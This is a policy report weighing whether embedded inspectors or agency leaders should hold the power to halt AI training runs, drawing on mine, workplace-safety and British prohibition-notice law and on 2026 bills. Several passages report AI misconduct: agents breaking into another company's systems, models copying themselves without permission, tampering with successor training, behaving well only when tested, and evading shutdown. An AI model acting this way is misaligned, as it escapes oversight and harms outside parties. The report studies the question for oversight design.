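# Should individual technical inspectors at AI developers be able to halt training runs?

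## What halting a training run means and who can order it today

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, produce each model in a training run. During a run, a large cluster of chips spends weeks or months adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to users. Several 2026 proposals would station outside inspectors inside these companies, and several would let government stop a run in an emergency. Together they raise the question of whether an inspector who sees something alarming could stop the run, or whether that decision would belong to the head of an agency.

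### Training runs and checkpoints

A training run usually begins with pretraining. The model predicts what comes next in passages of text, and the training software adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the prediction. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming skill. Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a piece of software, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to favor whatever earned high scores. To do these tasks, the model runs code, opens files and sometimes connects to a network, so it is already acting on other machines, in a limited way, before training is finished.

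During training, the software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model from which the run can resume. Without checkpoints, a run of several months would have to start over each time a chip failed. Staff can also load a checkpoint to test or use the unfinished model while the run continues.

Outside testers have mostly seen only the last of these copies, shortly before the public did. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a post by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that this is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. A model with aims its makers did not intend might start running copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and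 behave well for that reason. In the summer's best-known accident, agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Apollo Research says that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the events behind the accident, because the trouble began much earlier in development.

A model's capabilities can also make it dangerous before it is announced. Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. Some checkpoint must have had that ability before the announcement, and anyone who stole that checkpoint would have had it too.

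Halting a run can mean several things, and the developer loses much more from some than from others. In a pause, operators save a checkpoint, stop the chips and later resume from the same point. An abrupt stop loses a little more, because any work done since the last checkpoint is gone. Operators can also restrict part of a run and let the rest continue, for example by cutting the model off from a network, withdrawing one set of practice tasks, or barring staff from using recent checkpoints in their own work. Ending a run means abandoning the model, though its checkpoints remain until someone deletes them.

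None of these steps stops copies of the model that are already in use. If engineers are using last week's checkpoint to write code, that copy keeps running after training stops. A halt order, meaning a binding order to suspend a run, would have to cover those copies separately if the concern were internal use.

### Four questions about any stop

A switch is therefore only part of the power to halt a training run. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) divides any power to stop a dangerous technology into four questions: what operators can technically interrupt, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts.

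An ordinary training run is fairly simple to halt, because it sits on chips under one company's control and stopping them injures nobody. At a chemical plant, by contrast, an abrupt shutdown can cause the very release the operators feared. Halting a training run is no longer so simple once the model has been acting through tools on other machines. Perez observes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable AI agent can work out how its overseers mean to stop it and act to defeat them. It can also corrupt the evidence they would use to decide whether to stop it.

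The present dispute is mainly about who may stop a run, but the answer depends on what evidence is required and who can interpret it. Any rule needs a trigger, the evidence or event that must be present before anyone may order a halt. A simple trigger, such as an agent reaching the open internet, suits a lone inspector better than one that requires interpreting months of test results. If only the developer's engineers can interpret those results, an inspector with full legal power still depends on them.

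People with the authority to stop something may not use it, either. Perez recounts that in February 2026, riders at a transit station near Boston spent more than twenty minutes walking past a man caught at the foot of an escalator. All of them were free to press the marked stop button, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived. The man died ten days later.

Existing AI law answers few of the four questions. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. The European Union's AI Act, one of the more demanding, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems and that deployers suspend them in some circumstances. It does not specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence.

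American law provides even less authority to stop AI systems. Congress has enacted no regime for doing so, and the state statutes impose duties to report, assess or disclose. A June 2026 executive order on advanced AI disclaims any mandatory licence or permit for developing new models. Relevant bills include the federal FRONTIER Act and one in California. Perez also read the leading developers' own published safety frameworks and found none that provides for halting a model already running. He considers only systems in operation, so even the seven binding instruments are poor evidence that anyone outside a company may halt a model still in training.

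In a second part of the same study, two language models from different laboratories coded about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm under a protocol fixed in advance. In roughly eighty percent of the 1,213 incidents that Perez retained, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have, what was missing was mostly legal authority in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and mostly the technical means in cases of physical harm and AI agents. These incidents happened outside the laboratory, and a developer has far better control of its own cluster than a city has of someone else's chatbot. Still, the result suggests that a legal power over AI agents would achieve little without the equipment to carry it out.

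### What outsiders may do now

A developer's management can stop a training run at any time. Outsiders can be involved in three ways, all of which depend on the developer's consent.

Government testing is the oldest of these arrangements. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to a Commerce Department office now named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to do the same. The Next Web reported that the office has fewer than two hundred staff and has completed more than forty evaluations. Developers often submit versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can check whether the models would help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. But the office cannot block a release or compel a company to submit a model, and companies can withdraw at any time. The testing also happens before release, after most of the training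 is over.

A government request can still influence a developer. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 because the administration asked it to, and Perez attributes that delay to the voluntary agreements. That same month, the Commerce Department issued a binding order, an export-control directive, but it applied to two finished models that Anthropic had already released.

The newest role is that of the embedded evaluator, an outside expert whom a developer admits by agreement and who has access but no public authority. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its most capable models. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. He also proposed coordinated "capability checkpoints", meaning occasions for checking how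 capable models have become, not saved copies of a model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collects the replies. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work.

The evaluators would gain only access. Rosenbacke and colleagues concluded in October that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". Amodei had gone further on government's role earlier in the year, calling for mandatory third-party testing and an agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block or pull models that pose unacceptable risk, The Decoder reported. But an aviation-style inspection happens before a product ships, so his proposal also left control of the training run largely to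 the developer.

On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* described four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits, and reported that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. Neither outlet's summary of the terms mentions a power to halt a training run. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the companies' instructions as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

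Anthropic admitted its first evaluators under the September pledge within about a month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's conclusions.

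In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been removed and to state its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning behind those conclusions on trust.

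OpenAI followed on 16 November but gave less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as scoped rules of access. According to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. The article also quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, on the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messaging. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects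 the relationships to deepen.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disputes go to a contact at the company, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction for anyone interested in training runs, because a model still in training is an internal one.

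METR's work at OpenAI comes closest to inspecting a training run. Its evaluators will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) allow them to sample the run's checkpoints, the records of what the model did in training, and the alerts from the company's monitors. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but judges that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. If METR found something frightening in the run, nothing in the terms that OpenAI's assessors have described would let it halt the run. It could report the problem to the company and escalate it, but the company would decide whether to stop.

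An embedded inspector, by contrast, would have both public authority and standing access to the developer's staff, systems and records. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills sketches the kind of law that could create such a position. The legislature would forbid companies to train models above some threshold of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview employees and observe meetings. If they found serious risks, they could delay a deployment, require changes or revoke a licence. Wills assigns these powers to supervisors in general, so a legislature that wanted to add stop authority, the legal power to order that a run cease, would still have to decide whether to give it to the embedded inspector or to an official at the supervisor's headquarters.

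### The mine inspector and the OSHA inspector

American law contains both choices, in two statutes that the same cabinet department enforces. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine must determine how far it extends and order the operator to withdraw everyone from that area, except a few people such as those who will remove the hazard. The inspector issues the order on the spot, without approval from a superior or judge, and it stands until an inspector finds that the danger has passed. The operator can then challenge the order before an independent review commission.

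An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers most other private workplaces, has no such power. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the inspector warns the employer and the workers, asks the employer to remove the danger, and recommends that the Secretary of Labor seek a court order. Only a federal judge can compel the work to stop. In an emergency, the judge can issue an order before hearing from the employer, but it lasts at most five days. If the Secretary arbitrarily fails to seek an order, workers can sue to make the Secretary do so.

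The two statutes define imminent danger in similar terms, as a condition that could kill or seriously injure someone before normal procedures correct it. They differ in how many people must agree before work stops. In a mine, one official can order the stop, but the order covers only the dangerous area, so it is closer to restricting part of a training run than to ending one. In a factory, if the employer is unwilling to stop work, the inspector, the Secretary and a judge must all agree.

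For AI, the question is whether the embedded inspector should be able to halt a training run, or only agency leadership, the senior officials who answer to the president or governor and to the legislature. Under one option, the inspector could halt a run on the spot, as a mine inspector can by law halt work in a mine. Under a second, the inspector would investigate and recommend, but only agency leadership could order a halt. Under a third, the inspector could order a hold, which would halt the run at once but lapse after a short fixed time unless agency leadership confirmed it.

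## The case for giving the inspector the power to stop

*Who Can Say No?* makes the most developed case for letting the person on site decide. In it, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose turning the laboratories' new embedded evaluators into supervisors with the power to stop an action. They argue that someone who can only warn or recommend has no control, because control requires the power to interrupt an action in time to change the outcome, and some accountability for failing to use that power.

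### The supervisor in *Who Can Say No?*

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each laboratory host an independent team with the same access as an employee. Anthropic has already promised its evaluators this access, and the proposal would add independent funding and the authority to halt a defined set of actions. All participating laboratories would pay into a pooled fund run by an independent body, because a laboratory that pays its own examiners can stop paying when they disagree with it. Under the paper's test, a supervisor's independence depends on who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

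A supervisor with a concern would follow a written path, first to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to its board, then to the independent body. Each step would have a time limit, though the paper proposes no figures. The path ends with the stop authority, which covers a short, published list of actions. The suggested entries are starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems.

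This list includes starting a large run but not halting one under way. A supervisor could refuse to let a run begin, and could order agents back into their sandbox during reinforcement learning. But if a run began with the supervisor's agreement and produced alarming test results in its sixth week, none of the three entries would clearly apply. Letting the inspector halt runs would mean adding that power to the list.

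The authority belongs to the team, but one individual would exercise it. The paper specifies that "a person holds the stop" and that this person does not report to the chief executive, so that the laboratory cannot dismiss them. It does not name who would appoint the holder or who, other than the laboratory, could remove them. Others might be able to override the holder's decision. Each laboratory would publish a map of who holds each power and who can override it, and would put every override on record with a name and a reason.

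An independent body needs to be involved only when a stop has to last. Among the rules still to be written, Rosenbacke and colleagues list a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend. But the five-to-seven-member body they outline would have no power to stop anything. It would publish judgements, updated every six months, on whether laboratories have given adequate answers about who holds control. A body that had to decide within days whether a run should stay halted would need different powers and probably different members.

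The rules on evidence are also unwritten. Rosenbacke and colleagues list "what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts" among the things a contract must settle, along with a fast right of appeal. They acknowledge that a low threshold would disrupt safe work and a high one would let danger through, but they do not choose between them. They are even vaguer about whom the supervisor answers to. They concede that "there is no last checker, only the next one", and say that someone would record and review the supervisor's decisions, including decisions not to act, but they do not identify the reviewer.

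The arrangement could begin without a new law, by adding a clause to the contract that gives evaluators their access. The power to stop a run would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign would not be bound alone. Until a legislature acted, that power would rest on the contract, without public authority, and a laboratory that could lose years of work to a stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that lasting oversight will need a statute.

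This design is in tension with the reasons for it. The supervisor is supposed to be able to stop a run without persuading others, yet an ordinary stop comes after the supervisor has taken the concern to an executive, a board and an outside body. The emergency stop therefore matters most. The strongest version of the position is that a statute should let a named inspector inside the laboratory halt a run at once when a published trigger occurs. The laboratory would neither pay the inspector nor be able to dismiss them, and the developer could appeal after the halt.

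### Why one person, and why that person

Before a rocket launch, each station in mission control reports whether it is ready, and a single refusal holds the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this practice to argue that a person who sees a danger should not have to persuade someone who does not. The argument has three premises. Early evidence is often hard to convey, since it may consist of a few strange entries in a run's logs. The executives or officials who would need convincing know less about the run and may have reasons to continue it. The run also continues while the two sides argue. The person who sees the danger should therefore be able to stop the run before convincing anyone else.

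This argument assumes that the inspector sees the danger. In the OpenAI accident, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. An inspector reading the same logs in May could have halted the agents' work only if the rules allowed a stop over unexplained traffic. The argument is therefore most useful where the rules permit a stop on suspicion, though such rules also make it more likely that an inspector will halt a run that is not dangerous.

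A developer loses time by acting on an inspector's warning, so it will tend to act only if it believes that ignoring the warning could lead to an order to stop. Warnings therefore work only if the inspector can give that order. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this point from the theory of responsive regulation, in which a regulator starts with conversation and steps up the pressure as needed. They add that bank supervisors use their milder measures a thousand times for every use of the strongest. The number is a figure of speech, but it illustrates their point that a credible power to give orders rarely has to be used.

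The premises establish that somebody must be able to give the order, but not that it must be the inspector. If an agency head reliably backed the inspectors, a developer would take their warnings just as seriously. The argument favours the inspector only if leaders are slow or reluctant to act, as the Swiss regulator was in using its strongest power before Credit Suisse collapsed.

The inspector's more distinctive advantage is closeness to the work. Many problems start small, and an inspector who knows the run can tell which part is at fault and order operators to cut one group of agents off from the network while the rest of the training continues. An official at headquarters learns of the problem later, from a summary, and may see no option between halting everything and halting nothing. If so, an inspector's stops will come earlier and cover less. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite research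 finding that organisations that run hazardous systems unusually reliably tend to watch for weak signals, protect dissent and let people interrupt routine work. But an inspector who works near the engineers could still halt more than necessary, so the law would have to require narrow stops, as American mining law does by confining an inspector's order to the dangerous area.

The remaining argument is about blame. Members of a committee can each treat its decision as somebody else's. If people take more care over decisions they will have to defend personally, one named inspector should have the power to stop a run and should have to explain any failure to use it. Personal exposure can also distort judgement, and Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. An inspector might similarly halt every doubtful run, or none,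 depending on which mistake would do more harm to their career. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have reviewers judge how the inspector reached a decision, not how it turned out. They accept that this would reduce the problem without removing it.

The argument about blame weighs against giving the power to a committee, but hardly against giving it to an agency head, who is also a named person. The case for giving it to inspectors in particular depends on what they know that their superiors do not, and on how much of that knowledge is lost when they pass it up.

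### Prohibition notices in Britain

British health and safety inspectors have held a similar power for about fifty years under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. An inspector may serve a prohibition notice on whoever controls an activity if the inspector "is of the opinion" that it involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The notice must identify what creates the risk, and it forbids the activity until the employer has dealt with that cause.

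Inspectors need to establish little else, according to *Types of notice* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's national regulator of workplace safety. The employer need not have broken any law, and the risk no longer has to be imminent, because that requirement has been repealed. This makes the British power wider than the American mine inspector's. An inspector can also forbid an activity before it starts, much as Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a supervisor refuse the start of a large run.

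An inspector can make the notice take effect immediately or after a set period. HSE advises a delay only where stopping at once would be more dangerous than carrying on for a while, as can happen in the middle of an industrial process. An AI inspector could likewise delay a halt to give operators time to save a checkpoint and shut down any agents working on outside systems.

The employer has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal. The activity stays forbidden in the meantime unless the tribunal suspends the notice, and anyone who continues it commits a crime even if the tribunal later cancels the notice. The tribunal gives due regard to the inspector's expertise but reaches its own view of the facts. According to HSE's drafting guidance for inspectors, *Improvement and prohibition notices*, the regulator must prove its case on the balance of probabilities.

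A dispute over a North Sea oil installation tested how the power to stop works when the inspector is wrong. The UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018) recounts that in April 2013 an inspector found corrosion on the stairways and gratings leading to the helicopter deck, which was the main way on and off the installation. The inspector judged that people could fall through and served a notice. Chevron appealed in May and had the metalwork taken away for testing in July. According to a March 2014 report, every piece passed the British Standard strength test except one panel, which an inspector had damaged by hitting it with a fire axe to see how corroded it was.

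HSE argued that the tribunal should consider only what the inspector knew, or should have known, on the day. On that basis the tribunal would have upheld a modified notice. The Supreme Court ruled that the tribunal could also use the later tests, and so had been entitled to cancel the notice, although the inspector had been "fully justified" in serving it. The judges did not think this would make inspectors timid, and reasoned that an inspector might even feel less inhibited knowing that a tribunal could correct a mistake. The ruling is a useful model for AI because it separates whether the inspector acted properly from whether the danger was real. A developer could get a mistaken stop lifted without showing that the inspector had been careless.

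British law also protects inspectors from some personal liability for their mistakes. In *Harris v Evans and Health and Safety Executive* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had negligently made excessive demands of bungee-jump operators was not liable to them, because the inspector's duty was to the public. Without similar protection, an AI inspector might hesitate to halt an expensive training run for fear of being liable for losses they could never repay.

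The British statute gives the decision to one inspector, but in practice the regulator provides advice. Under *Notice*, an internal HSE procedure, line managers give authoritative guidance when an inspector faces a problematic or sensitive issue before serving a notice. The inspector on the Chevron installation had brought three specialist colleagues.

Inspectors use the power often. The *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025) records over 13,200 inspections and about 1,200 prohibition notices in the year to March 2025. Inspectors also issued about 3,200 improvement notices, which give an employer at least 21 days to correct a breach of the law. The law firm DAC Beachcroft gives higher figures for the year before, about 1,800 prohibition notices and 5,200 improvement notices. Prohibition notices, which stop an activity, made up roughly a quarter of all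 notices in both years. Bridges, in *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*, reports that the total then rose to over 4,800 notices from nearly 15,000 inspections in the latest year, but does not separate the two kinds.

These figures are good evidence that a regulator can let individual inspectors stop work routinely without shutting down industry. They also complicate the argument about warnings, because British inspectors issue one prohibition for every two or three improvement notices, not one for every thousand. In HSE's own figures, 91 percent of employers and others with legal duties said the outcome of a visit was proportionate to the risk. But that percentage covers all visits, most of which ended without a prohibition notice, and the totals don't show how many notices were wrongful or how many dangers inspectors missed.

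### The Toyota cord

Rosenbacke and colleagues also cite the andon cord, which they say any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the whole factory. They consider it equally important that nobody may punish a worker for pulling it.

Toyota's cord gives a worker less power than an immediate stop would. *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), from the manufacturing management website LeanBlog, quotes the company's description of the procedure. A worker who notices a problem pulls the cord, which lights a lamp, and a supervisor hurries over to help. The line keeps moving to a fixed position, where each worker has finished one complete job. Another LeanBlog article (2026) estimates that the supervisor may have only 5 to 30 seconds to respond. If the two fix the problem in time, the supervisor pulls the cord again and the line never stops, which is how most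 pulls end. Even when the line does stop, small stocks of unfinished cars between segments let the rest of the factory keep working (LeanBlog, 2024).

The corrected version still supports part of the case for the inspector. A worker does not have to convince the supervisor to stop the line, because it will stop by itself unless the two of them solve the problem first. The burden is on whoever wants the line to keep moving. A similar rule for training runs would let an inspector start a short countdown, and the run would halt unless the developer's engineers explained or repaired the problem before it ended.

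People also have to use the power to stop. LeanBlog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report that workers at one Toyota plant pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while Ford's workers pulled theirs about twice. Both groups had a cord, so the way managers treated those who pulled it probably explains most of the difference. To guard against an unused power, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each laboratory to show that someone has used its stop or tested it under independent observation, or to admit that nobody has. A yearly drill in which the inspector actually halted a run for an hour would meet that standard and show whether the equipment worked.

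### Expensive stops and hidden faults

An obvious objection is that stopping a training run costs more than stopping a production line, and the faults are harder to see. LeanBlog (2007) describes a worker who stopped the line over a badly fitted seatbelt on a Camry. Five colleagues came over, soon saw what was wrong and fixed it. Toyota can tolerate thousands of cord pulls a week because most take only a few seconds of a supervisor's attention. Halting a training run leaves a very large cluster of chips idle while competitors continue, and investigators might need weeks to work out whether anything was wrong.

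The cost objection defeats the Toyota comparison but only weakens the British one. The UK Supreme Court acknowledged that a prohibition notice can do a business considerable harm through disruption, expense and damage to its reputation and its ability to win contracts. Parliament nevertheless let one inspector impose that harm before any hearing. Most notices probably cost far less than halting a frontier run, since HSE's typical examples are a defective scaffold and an unguarded power press. The British experience therefore supports letting an individual order an expensive stop, but not necessarily one as expensive as halting a frontier training run.

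The more serious difficulty is that faults in a model are harder to see than most workplace hazards. Inspectors do sometimes act on dangers that nobody could see by walking round a site. In July 2026, Bridges reports, HSE served its first prohibition notice on an occupational health provider, a firm that checks workers for signs of illness caused by their jobs. Its staff were inadequately trained, unqualified and unsupervised, which put workers at risk of serious and irreversible harm. But an inspector could establish this by checking qualifications and supervision against accepted standards. For much of what might go wrong inside a model, no accepted standard exists, and the model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

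The British precedent is a reasonable guide when the trigger is as easy to check as a missing qualification, for example when an agent reaches the open internet or a developer skips a required evaluation. Neither precedent helps much when the stop rests on an inspector's reading of ambiguous test results. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe their historical examples as illustrations, not as evidence that such arrangements would work for AI.

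Hidden faults also weaken the right of appeal that makes the British power tolerable. The judges in the Chevron case could tell inspectors not to worry about mistakes because a tribunal would later find out whether the metal was sound. The test report came eleven months after the notice, and a training run would often be finished or obsolete by then. Even with more time, an appeal panel might be unable to determine whether the model had been dangerous. The inspector would then have halted an expensive project on a judgement that nobody could confirm or refute, and the developer would have no equivalent of the metal test to clear its name.

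## The case for keeping the power with agency leaders

If nobody can tell afterwards whether a halted model was dangerous, people will judge the halt mainly by who ordered it and how they decided. A senior official who must give written reasons and answer to a legislature can defend an unprovable judgement better than an inspector acting alone. Most of the American lawmakers who proposed a stop power in 2026 would rely on outside experts or the companies themselves to report danger, and would leave the order to stop with a senior official or a central office.

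### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The most detailed procedure is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July after unveiling the plan with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess a developer's safety practices. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Lori Trahan, an IVO could consult unredacted records at any time. It would therefore see much of what an embedded inspector would, but the developer would hire it and it could not give orders.

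An emergency order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. "Imminent" means only that the risk is "present or impending". A government lawyer could therefore argue that a half-trained model with a dangerous ability already meets the test, even if nobody expects it to hurt anyone for months. The test for a mine inspector's order is narrower because it depends on how soon someone could be hurt.

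Once an IVO determines that a model poses such a risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Because the deadline depends on the organisation's determination, an examiner who notices something alarming in a run's logs must persuade colleagues before anyone has to tell the Secretary.

The Secretary alone decides what to do. The bill also creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would license the IVOs, receive incident reports from developers, and probably understand the run much better than the Secretary. The Secretary, the more political of the two officials, must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement.

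The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination, not a technical assessment. Normally the developer must first receive notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip that step by explaining in writing that the risk is too imminent to wait. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

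Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it requests one on that day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide the case, and the provisional order lapses on 15 April. A final order issued on 15 April would run until 14 July. One set of events could stop a run for four and a half months before the Secretary had to justify the halt again. The developer could, however, apply at any time to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

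At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must give the developer the information behind it. But the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary designates, also decides the outcome, so the department judges its own order. No court may review or suspend a provisional order until a final one exists, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Once the order is final, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. For the first six weeks, then, a developer would have less independent protection than a British employer, who can ask a tribunal to suspend an inspector's notice, even though the developer's order comes from a cabinet officer.

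Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison.

The Secretary could also tailor an order to cover all or part of a model's development, release or internal use, and make it depend on whether particular safeguards are in place. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model that the developer trains in substantial part on the original's outputs. An order could therefore reach copies that a halt to training alone would miss, and stop engineers from using a checkpoint to train a replacement.

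### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which contains these powers, would also prevent a federal inspector from ordering a halt. It is the "exclusive means" by which "any department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States", including the President, may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An embedded inspector on the Commerce Department's payroll would be such an employee. If the inspector ordered a run to stop because it might soon cause a catastrophe, nobody could enforce the order and the developer could sue. Another statute could grant inspectors this power only if it expressly referred to section 8.

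If the Secretary tried to get around this by letting inspectors issue orders in the Secretary's name, a developer would have a good argument that the Secretary must decide personally. Section 8 gives the authority to issue orders to the Secretary. It expressly allows the Secretary to designate someone to conduct the hearing, but includes no similar permission for issuing orders.

The clause applies only to action that rests wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk, so Congress could still let inspectors halt a run for another reason, such as a developer's failure to carry out a required test. It also binds only the federal government. A developer could still sign a contract that gives a private supervisor the power to stop its work, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. The drafters were probably thinking less about inspectors than about improvised federal action, such as the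 export-control directive of June 2026. Even so, anyone who wanted federal inspectors to stop dangerous runs would have to change the clause.

### Other proposals

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give inspectors a larger role and involve the courts sooner. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, calls for a standing team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. If an examiner saw an imminent risk of severe harm that neither federal standards nor the developer's own safety framework covered, they would have to report it immediately. Only senior federal officials in offices named in the statute could then order a halt, with advice from technical staff.

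The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The FRONTIER Act also sets a 72-hour limit, but it applies to the time an IVO has to deliver a warning.

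ARI's definition of covered models is also more useful in a dispute about training. Its blueprint includes a model still "undergoing training" if the developer intends to use at least 10²⁶ operations, a measure of total computing. The FRONTIER Act describes a frontier model as one whose training has already used more than that amount. Under the Act, a developer could try to argue that the Secretary has no power over a run in its early weeks, although the bill elsewhere counts companies that have only started training such a model.

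In one passage, ARI comes close to giving examiners the power that it reserves for officials. It wants each developer's safety framework to list the conditions for stopping development, and suggests that work should halt until any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate is resolved. ARI does not specify whose objection counts. If an examiner's does, the examiner could stop a run by disagreeing with the developer, without an order from an official.

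The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would put a different cabinet member in charge, the Secretary of Homeland Security. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the secretary would decide when to shut down or slow a model, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. Companies would have to report incidents and build the equipment to carry out an order, which would address the lack of technical means that Perez found in many incidents involving AI agents. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

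The possible triggers in that bill include at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, loss of control, and attempts by a model to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown. A Secretary can recognise ten deaths without help, but would depend on the technical judgement of the people who test a model to know whether it is hiding its abilities.

California's proposed ASSURE Act, AB 1, would place evaluators inside AI companies and give the state power to act. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December 2026. According to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign embedded evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Because the state would assign them, they would be closer to embedded inspectors than an IVO that the developer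 hires. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

The Assure Act would give the power to issue emergency orders to the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. Bauer-Kahan's office describes orders to contain a safety incident or disclose information about one, and does not mention training. But the Wall Street Journal reported that state officials could stop training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). The evaluators would be well placed to detect an emergency, but the Office of Emergency Services would decide how to respond.

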